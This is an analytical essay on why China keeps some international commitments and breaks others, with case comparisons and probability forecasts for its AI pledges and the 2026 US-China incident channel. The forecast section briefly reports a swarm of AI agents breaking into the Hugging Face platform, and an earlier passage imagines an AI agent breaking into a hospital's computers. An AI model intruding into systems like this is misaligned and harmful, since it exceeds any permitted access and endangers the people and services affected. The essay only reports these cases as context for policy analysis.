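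Chayes and Chayes think states sometimes exploit a treaty's ambiguity deliberately. Under a 1972 treaty, the Soviet Union could build certain radars only on the edge of its territory. It put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one about 700 kilometres from the border, and some observers thought the lack of an American reaction had encouraged it to do so.

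The enforcement school, represented by Downs and colleagues, expects a government to cheat on a demanding treaty unless it would lose more than it gains by cheating. The punishment therefore has to match the cheat's gain, which may be larger or smaller than the harm to the other party. By this standard the WTO's penalties are badly designed, because they match the harm to the complainant.

### The promises of a rising state

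The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain later, even one that both would prefer to war. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed how a shift in power produces this problem. A weak state promises a strong one a share of something valuable. If the weak state's power then grows enough, and quickly enough, it is "certain to want to renege". *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides might like the rising state to give a guarantee, but both know it would be worthless once that state was dominant.

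Suppose two states share a lake that yields 100 tonnes of fish a year, and the weaker state accepts 30 tonnes by treaty. If it fought for more, it could expect to win 30 tonnes but lose the equivalent of 10 in the fighting. That would leave it with 20, so it keeps the treaty. Twenty years later, it is strong enough to win 70 tonnes. With the same losses, it would end up with 60, twice what the treaty gives it. Its leaders will want to break the treaty even if the people who signed it were sincere.

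In general, a state will want to break a promise to accept a share *s* when

*pV − c > s*

where *V* is the value of the whole prize, *p* is the fraction of it the state could win by breaking the promise, and *c* is what breaking it would cost. If the fight in the example cost 45 tonnes instead of 10, the eastern state would be left with 25 and would keep the treaty despite its new strength.

Several of the other explanations also concern one part of this inequality. Fearon and Powell focus on *p*, which grows with power, while the enforcement school focuses on *c*. Centrality mostly concerns *V*, since a regime values its own survival very highly. Chayes and Chayes would object that governments seldom make such calculations and usually follow a rule until something forces them to reconsider it.

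### Xi Jinping's rule

Another view is that China's behaviour changed with its leader. *China and the Challenge to Global Order* (Jones and Yeo, 2022) says that China spent two decades trying to profit from international arrangements and now tries to subvert them in several but not all fields. *Things Fall Apart* (Fravel, 2015) found that China's good relations with its neighbours had begun to deteriorate as it asserted its claims at sea. The Government of Canada's *Brittle Might?* reports that Xi's circle of advisers is shrinking and that top-level decisions have become harder for outsiders to follow.

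Concentrated power may make China more likely to break commitments. A leader with few advisers is less likely to hear that breaking a promise would have serious consequences, and fewer colleagues could stop the leader from doing so. But concentrated power can also improve compliance, because a strong leader can make provinces and firms obey a treaty they would prefer to ignore.

The dates only partly support this view. The island building, the Hong Kong security law and the Galwan clash all happened under Xi. But under Hu Jintao, China missed its 2006 deadline for opening the card market, and under Xi it removed its export quotas on rare earths.

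### Chinese scholars' accounts

Chinese scholars tend to explain their country's conduct by its relations with other states. In *A Relational Theory of World Politics* (2018), Qin Yaqing argues that governments base their decisions partly on how close they are to the other party. If so, China's promises to friends should last longer than its promises to rivals. This fits Beijing's careful treatment of Russia. It also fits the pattern of China's rare earth magnet exports, which rose to Japan and Europe while American buyers could not get enough.

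Other cases do not fit these explanations well. The land border with Vietnam has held despite years of disputes at sea. The Hong Kong bookseller Lee Bo disappeared in December 2015, two months after Xi's state visit to London, which both governments had presented as the start of a "golden era" in their relations.

In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019), Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University classifies leading states partly by whether others can rely on them. He argues that a rising power gains followers by being trustworthy. This is as much advice to Beijing as an explanation of its conduct. Henry Gao's history of China in the WTO comes closer to an explanation. In his account, China's leadership lost faith in market reform after 2008.

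According to China Books Review (2026), Chinese thinkers now expect a long period of disorder and are more interested in how China can survive it than in designing a new order. A government that shares this expectation has less reason to protect its reputation, because it doubts that other states will keep their promises either. *Beyond U.S.-China Rivalry* blames the crisis at the WTO on disregard for the rules by both China and the United States, the trading system's two dominant powers. If that is right, at least some of China's breaches don't need an explanation specific to China.

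### Nine cases and seven explanations

In the table, "right" means an explanation would have led an informed observer to expect what happened, and "wrong" means it would have led them to expect something else. "None" means the explanation makes no prediction, because it either does not cover the case or would fit any outcome. The table omits the theories of Qin and Yan because they cover individual promises in too little detail.

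| Case | Unrest at home (Fravel) | Survival and division (Weiss and Wallace) | Several orders (Johnston) | Ambiguity and capacity (Chayes and Chayes) | Weak penalties (enforcement school) | Rising power (Fearon and Powell) | Xi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earth export limits: broken, then removed after a ruling | None | Right | None | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Card payments: market opened years late | None | Right | None | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
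| 2016 South China Sea award: rejected | None | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Hong Kong's freedoms of speech and assembly: broken | None | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Hong Kong's currency, customs and taxes: kept | None | None | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Settled land borders: mostly kept | None | None | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
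| Troop limits on the Indian border in 2020: broken | Wrong | Right | None | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| CFC-11 ban: broken, then corrected | None | Right | None | Right | Right | None | None |
| Moratorium on nuclear tests: kept, as far as anyone has shown | None | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

Some of these marks are debatable. On rare earths, Chayes and Chayes get credit because Beijing had believed that the GATT's exceptions covered its export taxes, but China no longer had that excuse when it lost over the same clause again. The moratorium on nuclear testing counts against Weiss and Wallace. They accept that the Chinese military's desire for landmines kept China out of the treaty banning them, so weapons designers' interest in testing should likewise have prevented the moratorium.

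The columns for rising power and Xi's rule are identical. China was already much stronger when Xi took over than when it made most of these promises, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart using cases from his time. Both explanations also fail in five of the nine cases, because they imply that all commitments would weaken, and many did not.

The enforcement school does best, getting eight cases right. But that score probably overstates its accuracy, because an observer who knows the outcome can nearly always find a penalty that was large enough to explain why China kept a commitment, or too small to stop China breaking it.

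### The hardest cases

#### Hong Kong's economic clauses

Beijing absorbed Hong Kong's politics but left its customs and tax systems separate, even as the city's economy fell from about 18 per cent of the size of the mainland's in 1997 to less than 3 per cent by 2020. The commitments on all three were in the same treaty with the same weak partner, and China was equally strong and had the same leader in each case. Neither China's strength nor Xi's leadership alone can therefore explain why Beijing kept some of these commitments and broke others.

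The enforcement school can explain the difference if it counts punishment by people outside the treaty. Britain can do little to enforce either group of clauses. But banks and investors would leave if Beijing abolished the Hong Kong dollar's convertibility, and mainland companies that raise money in the city would bear much of the cost. Jailing a publisher also frightens some investors, but evidently too few to deter Beijing.

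Weiss and Wallace's theory could have explained either outcome in Hong Kong, because economic growth is a reason to leave its separate system alone and nationalism is a reason to absorb it. This case is therefore not counted as support for the theory in the table. Johnston's account does better because he expects China to support trade rules more than rules about political rights.

#### The land borders

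Tajikistan could do almost nothing to China if Chinese troops moved a boundary marker, so the enforcement school would predict border violations there. Fravel found that China compromised in eight disputes during the 1990s, while its power was growing rapidly, which is even harder to reconcile with Fearon and Powell's theory. Their theory predicts that a rising state will wait for better terms or take the land back later.

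Defenders of these theories can plausibly reply that the land was worth little, or that seizing it would have alarmed China's other neighbours. But the land China gave to Burma had a strategic highway running through it, and fear of alarming the neighbours did not stop China from building bases in the Spratlys.

Chayes and Chayes can explain China's respect for its settled borders more easily, because a surveyed border is precise and a government can comply by not crossing it. But they also point out that Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia throughout the years in which it invaded Iran and Kuwait, and that nobody knows how to weigh the borders it respected against the invasions. Most governments respect most of their borders, so correctly predicting that China would do the same is only modest evidence for an explanation.

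#### Galwan

Fravel's theory poorly explains China's behavior on the Indian frontier in the spring of 2020. China was dealing with a pandemic, an economic slump and the aftermath of the Hong Kong protests. Under the theory, its leaders should have wanted calm on the frontier, but they massed troops there. Fravel could answer that there was no rebellion near the border for India to help suppress. That may be right, but the theory also covers crises of legitimacy, and early 2020 looked like one.

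The rising-power explanation fits the long-term trend. China's economy was less than twice the size of India's when the two countries signed the 1993 agreement, and more than five times the size by 2020. But the trend does not explain why China acted in 2020 in particular, or why it agreed to new patrol arrangements in 2024 and withdrew some forces in 2025, when it was no weaker.

Ambiguity helps to explain which rules were broken. The limit on troops, which gave no number, failed in May, while the simple ban on gunfire held even during the fighting in June. But China did not deploy a division because it misunderstood a clause, so ambiguity made the limit easier to break but does not explain why China broke it. New Indian roads and positions near the line may have been the reason, and none of the seven explanations covers such local triggers.

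#### CFC-11

Three explanations fit the CFC-11 emissions, so the case is hard to use to choose between them. Chayes and Chayes would say that Beijing lacked the inspectors to control thousands of small foam makers. Weiss and Wallace would expect firms that lose from a treaty to evade it. The enforcement school would point out that the legal substitute was more expensive and less effective, so firms profited from cheating as long as nobody caught them.

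The Chinese crackdown may not have caused all of the later drop in emissions, so the drop does not establish why the violations happened. It would be more informative to know whether violations returned in provinces where inspectors had good equipment but fines stayed low. If they did, the main problem was weak incentives to comply.

### When "core interest" explains nothing

Critics and defenders of China often agree that it keeps its word until a "core interest" is at stake. This explains a breach only if observers can identify the core interest independently of the breach. If the evidence that Hong Kong's freedoms threatened a core interest is that China suppressed them, the explanation is circular. In terms of the inequality, the observer has inferred that *V* was large from the breach itself.

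A 2011 Chinese white paper, *China's Peaceful Development*, lists the country's core interests as sovereignty, national security, territorial integrity, national reunification, the political system and social stability, and the conditions for sustainable economic and social development. Although the list predates most of the breaches, it is so broad that almost any serious commitment touches something on it, including a promise to buy soybeans. Territorial integrity is on the list, yet China gave up most of its claim in the Pamirs and has stood by the settlement.

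Even Chinese officials disagree about what is vital. During the talks on joining the WTO, telecommunications officials who wanted protection from competitors argued that foreign internet companies would steal economic secrets and help dissidents undermine the party. Their industry won more protection than many others. Weiss and Wallace cite this episode to show that groups can make their own business look central to the regime's survival. It also poses a problem for their theory, because outsiders cannot easily measure how central an issue is when officials exaggerate its importance.

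The objection applies to interests of every kind. Chayes and Chayes argue that no calculation can give a "nontautological" answer to whether a state kept a treaty only when doing so was in its interest. That is too pessimistic if an analyst writes down beforehand which issues matter most to Beijing and what would make them matter more, and then checks whether China acts accordingly.

In Hong Kong, Beijing tolerated the withdrawal of the 2003 security bill, which suggests that it did not yet see the city's freedoms as a threat to its rule. By 2020 it had faced two much longer protest movements, and some of the protesters wanted independence. A theory that Beijing breaks its promises of civil liberties once people use them to challenge its control could have predicted that it would become less tolerant. Unlike a label applied afterwards, the theory could also have been proved wrong.

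### Which explanations survive

Fravel's theory still holds as an explanation of when China signs border agreements. Johnston's scheme is a useful starting point for forecasts because observers can judge China's support for a set of rules from its votes and speeches before any particular breach. China's rising power and Xi's rule may have made some breaches more likely, but neither can explain why China breaks some promises and keeps others.

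On the best account, China is most likely to break a commitment deliberately when the commitment obstructs something the leadership considers vital and the other side cannot impose a heavy penalty. Both conditions held for Hong Kong's freedoms and the 2016 South China Sea arbitration award. The ban on gunfire at the Indian border held from 1996 until September 2020. The territory there mattered a great deal, but a breach could have started a war. On the Tajik border, China would face little penalty for a breach, but the land also matters little to it. Ambiguity and weak capacity explain most of the remaining cases.

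This explanation fits the nine cases better than any single theory does, partly because it was devised after examining them. It also does not easily explain the card market, where neither condition clearly held after the 2012 ruling. UnionPay was hardly vital to the party's survival, and the United States could have asked for permission to retaliate.

New evidence could test whether Xi or China's power better explains Beijing's behaviour. If that behaviour changes under Xi's successor while China stays equally strong, Xi mattered more. Party records from before 2020 would show whether leaders already saw Hong Kong's freedoms as a threat and what drawbacks they expected from a crackdown. Fravel was able to use party histories and memoirs to study the older border settlements, but historians may wait decades for comparable sources on Xi's decisions.

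Hong Kong's economic clauses provide a way to test, without archives, the enforcement school's view that China keeps commitments because it fears punishment. If Beijing took over the city's customs or currency while investors could still punish it heavily, that view would be seriously mistaken. If the mainland's financial centres replaced Hong Kong and Beijing still left the clauses alone until 2047, fear of punishment could not be the whole reason it had kept them.

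## What China has promised about AI

China's promises to other governments about AI are political pledges and, like Xi's remark about the Spratlys, are not legally binding. The Council of Europe opened the first AI treaty for signature in September 2024, and the United States signed that month, but China has not signed it.

The four main pledges vary widely in formality. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 is a single text that 28 countries endorsed, whereas the "minimum guardrails" of November 2026 are known only as a phrase in news reports. But a more formal pledge is not necessarily easier to check.

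### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union endorsed the summit's declaration. They agreed that AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe" and that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. They also resolved to support research on the safety of such models and to develop their own policies to deal with the risks.

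It is hard to think of anything China could do that would clearly break the Bletchley Declaration. The governments that signed it promised to collaborate only "as appropriate" and acknowledged that their approaches might differ. If a Chinese company released a model that helped people make a dangerous virus, critics could fairly say that Beijing had ignored the spirit of the declaration, but not that it had broken a promise to run a test, issue a report or delay a release.

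China has done some of what it endorsed at Bletchley. For example, it nominated an expert to the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that grew out of the summit. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to identify thresholds at which the risks from a model would become severe. China attended but did not sign. This did not breach the Bletchley Declaration, which did not oblige anyone to accept more specific terms later.

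### Human control over nuclear weapons

Xi met President Biden in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. The White House wrote in its summary that the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary included the same point. The leaders did not sign a joint document, but the matching summaries are good evidence that both sides accepted the statement.

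This commitment was new for China. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

The pledge requires China to keep a person in charge of deciding whether to launch. It does not stop China from using AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets or pass on orders. Suppose a warning system reports an attack and recommends a launch, and an officer with four minutes to decide presses the button because the system has never been wrong in an exercise. China would have kept to the wording because a human made the decision, even though the machine's output largely determined it. This would look like circumvention, and the risk grows if China adopts a policy of launching as soon as it detects an attack, which the Pentagon believes it is preparing to do.

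Outsiders cannot tell whether China is keeping this pledge without examining the software and procedures of its nuclear command, which no nuclear power would let a rival do. Nobody has produced evidence of a breach or direct evidence of compliance. China probably finds the pledge easy to keep, since the Communist Party has always controlled the country's nuclear weapons tightly and has no obvious reason to let a computer decide when to use them.

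### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

The Biden administration held one formal meeting on AI with Chinese officials, in Geneva in May 2024. The Trump administration returned to the subject during the trade talks before Xi's visit to Washington. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next day, in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. Chinese state media confirmed only that the two teams had discussed AI (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

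Both governments announced an agreement less than a week later. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints the passage on AI. The Chinese version is point seven of *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

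The table compares these texts and adds what officials said about AI in September and after the leaders met again in November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Talks (September) | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warnings (September) | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
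| Misuse (September) | Not in the passage on the dialogue | The leaders agreed to prevent the misuse and abuse of AI together |
| Human control (November) | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions | Xi said the two countries should keep AI under human control |

The governments agree on the main points, and the first difference is a minor one over terminology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new name. Within hours, China's Foreign Ministry published a text that used "AI" throughout. China may have agreed to the name and then not used it, but more likely the White House described its own preference as a joint decision. This is a small reason for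 caution when an American official is the only source for something China has supposedly agreed to.

The promise about misuse appears only in Chinese accounts, and its wording became firmer over two days. At the talks on September 24, Xi told Trump that the two countries "can" guard together against the misuse or malicious use of AI. On September 26, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that the leaders had "agreed" to prevent it jointly, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Wang did not name any measure that China would take, so a cyberattack by criminals using a Chinese model would not show that Beijing had broken its word, although an American official could quote Wang in response.

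#### What the channel requires

On its face, the agreement obliges the two governments to set up a line of communication, but it gives no deadline and doesn't require either government to send a warning. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

If an AI agent run by a company in Hangzhou broke into the computers of a hospital in Ohio, and Beijing sent no warning after the company found out, American officials would have good reason to be angry. But they could not show that China had broken a commitment, because it has not publicly promised to report such an incident. Beijing might also say truthfully that the company had never told it.

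Governments have written much clearer terms for nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, China joined a binding convention that requires a state to notify other countries "forthwith" if an accident there could send a significant amount of radiation across their borders. The notice must give the time, place and nature of the accident. An investigator can compare the date of the notice with the date of the accident to see whether the state delayed. The published terms of the AI channel don't specify what triggers a warning, how soon it must be sent or what it must contain.

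A line of communication without rules can still be useful, because officials who already know each other can clear up a misunderstanding faster than strangers can. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. On that view, the main test is whether the meetings take place.

### What happened in November

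On November 10, Bessent said he expected the dialogue in Shenzhen to create the channel and to let the two sides share methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. This was a little more specific than the September text, but it was only an American's description of what the channel should do. A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

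Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific-rim economies. It is unclear whether the AI Dialogue itself met. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

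The November exchange is the only one of China's main AI pledges with a date, which makes it the easiest to check. China kept the pledge if officials met, but if they did not, the United States missed the date too, and it would be unfair to blame China without knowing who cancelled. By late November, there was no public sign that the channel was working or that either side had used it.

#### The "minimum guardrails"

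BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said that both were strongly interested in superintelligence and had talked about it, but had not discussed a definition. It is unclear which government chose the word "guardrails", which does not appear in Xinhua's report of the meeting.

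The phrase could refer to the dialogue and the channel, to a limit on military AI, or to something officials have yet to negotiate. Global rules seem unlikely, because on the same day Trump spoke against international regulation that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Until somebody publishes a text, China cannot keep or break this commitment, and a critic who lists it among China's promises would be relying on a headline.

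#### Humans in military decisions

Bessent made a more substantial claim on November 20, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If he is right, the leaders went far beyond the 2024 pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons.

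But Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions," which would include a drone choosing which truck to hit. Later in the interview he said no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, a rule that would let the drone choose its own truck once a general had ordered the attack.

The Chinese government has not confirmed either version. In the official summary, reproduced in the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". He does not mention weapons or armed forces. But his words are broad enough to include them, and Beijing has not contradicted Bessent, so the two leaders may well have said something of the kind to each other. Still, premise 1 of the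 critics' argument requires a commitment by China, and an American minister's televised summary is weak evidence of one, as the dispute over the supposed Scarborough Shoal deal suggests.

Even a confirmed agreement would depend on what counts as human involvement. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined them very narrowly, as lethal weapons that operate without human control throughout a mission and cannot be switched off once started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. If Beijing reads the Shenzhen understanding this narrowly, it could automate almost everything without breaking the agreement.

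China and the United States have both avoided putting similar principles in writing. Neither joined a declaration on human control over AI weapons that France promoted in February 2025. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for such weapons and called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. China and the United States declined to sign, although the declaration was not legally binding. China had endorsed a vaguer call to action at the first of these conferences, in The Hague in 2023, but not the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in 2024, which the United States supported.

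Refusing to sign breaks no promise, and declining terms a government does not mean to follow is more honest than signing them. But the refusals make Bessent's claim more surprising, because both governments would have accepted in November roughly what they had turned down in February.

### Declarations of aim

Chinese leaders talk about AI much more often than they promise anything about it. A commitment names a specific action and a date, so others can check whether it was kept. China's Vice-President Han Zheng stated an aim rather than a commitment when he told the UN in September 2026 that governments should "develop AI for the positive and for good". Xi's speech on AI in Shanghai in July 2026 and the State Council Information Office's June 2026 white paper on global governance also count as statements of aims. So does Beijing's offer of AI as a public good for smaller countries, at least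 until it specifies what it will provide, to whom and when.

These declarations are useful evidence of how Beijing wants other governments to see it, and a critic may fairly compare them with its conduct. But because they state aims, China does not breach them by falling short or comply with them by repeating them. Xi's November sentence about human control is on the border between an aim and a commitment, because he said what both countries "should" ensure without saying what China would do.

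Chinese companies have also made pledges, such as the safety commitments 17 of them signed in December 2024, but a company cannot make a promise on behalf of the state.

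## What the record predicts about AI commitments

Premise 4 of the critics' argument is that AI commitments resemble the ones on their lists in the respects that matter. China's AI pledges are too new and mostly too vague to have much of a record, so a forecast has to start from commitments on other subjects, and it depends heavily on which subjects are chosen.

### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters call a group of similar past cases a reference class. They use the share of those cases in which something happened as a first estimate, then adjust it for anything unusual about the new case. But every case belongs to many classes. An insurer pricing a car policy for a 19-year-old librarian could start from the accident rate of 19-year-old drivers or that of librarians, and would get very different answers.

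Of the ten trade commitments counted here, China kept five: the tariff cuts, the end of import quotas, open trading rights, the pause in the October 2025 rare earth controls and, so far, the soybean purchases. It broke four, on export taxes, subsidy reports, card payments and the Phase One purchases. It partly kept its Phase One promises on intellectual property law. If that one counts as half, China kept 55 per cent of the ten.

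Six other commitments concern unresolved territorial disputes: Xi's statement on the Spratlys, the 2002 declaration, the 2016 award, the troop limit and the gunfire ban on the Indian border, and the 1998 treaty with Bhutan. China kept one of the six, or 17 per cent, and that one is the gunfire ban, which is a generous count given the warning shots of 2020. If all territorial commitments are counted, including the twelve settled land borders, China kept 13 out of 18, or 72 per cent, which is better than its rate on trade.

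These cases are not a random sample, so the percentages are only rough starting points. A critic and a defender could both cite China's record on territory and start with estimates 55 percentage points apart.

### Features that might carry over

Comparing the commitments China kept with those it broke suggests what to adjust for in predicting whether it would keep one on AI. In Hong Kong, Beijing kept the clauses on money and customs and broke the ones that protected its opponents, so a commitment seems to be at more risk the more it affects the Communist Party's survival in power. Precise terms also seem to help, since on the Indian border the ban on gunfire outlasted the limit on troops, which didn't specify a number. Visibility probably matters too. China cut its tariffs on time, and importers would have noticed if it hadn't, but it left local subsidies out of its WTO reports for a decade.

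China is also more likely to keep a commitment when the other side can retaliate. Indian soldiers can shoot back, whereas Britain had little left to withhold after 1997. Some promises require China to give up more as it grows stronger. It sacrifices more by leaving the Spratlys unarmed once it has a large navy to support from there, but no more than it did in 2002 by leaving a barren valley to Tajikistan.

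The table applies these features to three commitments that China has made or that American officials expect it to make. It also applies them to a hypothetical agreement that would limit how much computing power either country may use to train an AI model and that inspectors could verify.

| Feature | AI incident channel | Human control of nuclear launch | Exchange of testing methods | Verified limit on training |
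|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the regime's survival? | Only if a warning would expose a serious failure | Yes, but the party wants to keep control anyway | No | Yes |
| Precise terms? | No | Partly, since machines may still advise | No | Yes, by assumption |
| Visible breach? | An unanswered alert is visible, an unsent warning may not be | No | Absence is visible, holding back is not | Yes, if the inspections work |
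| Can the United States answer in kind? | Yes, by keeping quiet itself | Yes, but it would be mad to | Yes | Yes, by training larger models |
| Does the cost grow with China's strength? | Slightly | Probably not | Slightly, as Chinese methods become worth hiding | Yes |

### The military hotlines

The incident channel has a much closer precedent than China's commitments on trade or territory. The United States and China agreed in 1998 to set up a telephone link between their leaders, and in 2008 to set up one between their defence ministries. Crises over nearly three decades have given them occasions to use these links.

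On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador. Two years earlier, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, China's leader Jiang Zemin had refused for several days to take President Clinton's call.

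The defence link did little to change this. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, a navy adviser recalls that the phone in Beijing "just rang", and officials spoke about 24 hours later. After Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, neither the US defence secretary nor the country's top general could reach his Chinese counterpart. Beijing also cancelled three sets of military talks, which resumed only after Xi and Biden met in November 2023.

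The best-known failure came in February 2023, hours after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Shows ‘Concerning Lack of Interest’ in Talks, DOD Says* reported that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call to make sure Beijing did not misread the shootdown. The Chinese defence minister declined, and his ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

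The link did work in the autumn of 2020, when General Mark Milley used it to assure his Chinese counterpart that President Trump was not about to start a crisis before the election. Of six attempts by Americans to reach Beijing in a crisis (1999, 2001, 2009, 2020, 2022 and 2023), three seem to have got through within about a day, and at most one within a few hours.

Most of these silences were probably not breaches. Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023) explains that under the 2008 agreement, one capital requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond. Because a refusal counts as a response, China could comply with the agreement's terms while leaving the Americans with nobody to talk to. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, said Chinese staff answered test calls and holiday greetings, but on anything sensitive they promised to check with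 their leaders and then nothing happened.

Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for China's reluctance to use crisis hotlines. Beijing thinks a hotline makes American spy flights and naval patrols near China feel safer to the people who order them, which might encourage more of them. It also sees crises as chances to gain leverage. And in the Chinese system, nobody wants to speak to a foreigner until the top leaders have decided what to say, which can take days.

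The newest evidence is mixed. In September 2024 China notified Washington before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific, and the Pentagon welcomed the notice. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). They were still negotiating in mid-November. The South China Morning Post's sources, as relayed by the Russian magazine Profile, blamed the delay on disagreements inside the American administration.

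### Four forecasts

The forecast depends heavily on which class a forecaster starts from, even when the adjustment that follows is the same. The adjustment is easiest to make in odds. A 55 per cent chance means odds of 55 to 45, or 1.22. If a commitment's other features double the odds, they become 2.44, and the chance rises to 2.44 ÷ 3.44, or 71 per cent. For live territorial disputes, the starting odds are 1 to 5, or 0.2. Doubling them gives odds of 0.4, or a chance of only 29 per cent.

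The choice between trade and territory already captures most of the difference in how closely a commitment bears on the regime's survival. The multipliers in the table therefore reflect the other features and how much China would lose by complying at all. The multipliers and the last column are both judgements, and the last column also accounts for evidence about each commitment.

| What would count as keeping the commitment | Multiplier | From trade | From live territorial disputes | Forecast |
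|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel: China gives a substantive answer within a day of the first serious American alert | 1 | 55 per cent | 17 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Nuclear launch: China gives no machine the authority to launch before 2031 | 15 | 95 per cent | 75 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Testing methods: Chinese officials share usable methods at least once by the end of 2027 | 2 | 71 per cent | 29 per cent | 60 per cent |
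| Training limit with verification: no serious breach in three years | 3 | 79 per cent | 38 per cent | 50 per cent |
| The same limit without verification | 0.5 | 38 per cent | 9 per cent | 15 per cent |

Changing the class moves each forecast by 20 to 42 points, so two people who agree on every fact about an AI commitment could still disagree by that much about how likely China is to keep it.

#### The incident channel

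China will probably set up the channel and answer test messages on it by the end of 2027, with a probability of perhaps 85 per cent, because it did both with the military link. The hotline record suggests about a 50 per cent chance of a useful answer within a day in an emergency, but the forecast is lower than that because the two most recent attempts failed.

The estimate isn't lower still because Beijing's main objection to hotlines, that they make American patrols safer, applies less to a line for AI incidents. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) mentions that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. If a similar swarm got into Chinese hospitals, Beijing would badly want to know whether Washington had sent it. The successful call of 2020 took place in a similar situation, when China feared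 an attack and wanted to hear that none was coming.

China is less likely to warn promptly about a Chinese model, with perhaps a 25 per cent chance, because somebody would have to admit a failure. The best precedent is Covid-19. Binding health rules require governments to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO's office in China learned of the first cases from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, and Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome for more than a week before anyone published it. When local officials hide bad news from the central government, it cannot pass that news on to the United States. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the AI channel has no role for private companies, which would usually be the first to know.

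Better design could raise these odds. Freeman and McFarland cite a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-only line on which an official can acknowledge a message without replying to it. A duty officer in Beijing could do that without waiting for the leadership.

#### Human control of nuclear launch

*Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) called the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons the most significant result of the two countries' AI talks. It is also the easiest of the four commitments to keep, because the party doesn't want a computer to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

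The remaining doubt comes from the fear of a first strike. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of an attack may want a system that can retaliate without them, and the Soviet Union built a partly automatic one in the 1980s. Since no outsider can check compliance, the 95 per cent estimate is based almost entirely on China's motives, and it would be little evidence of Chinese good faith even if it proved right.

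#### Exchange of testing methods

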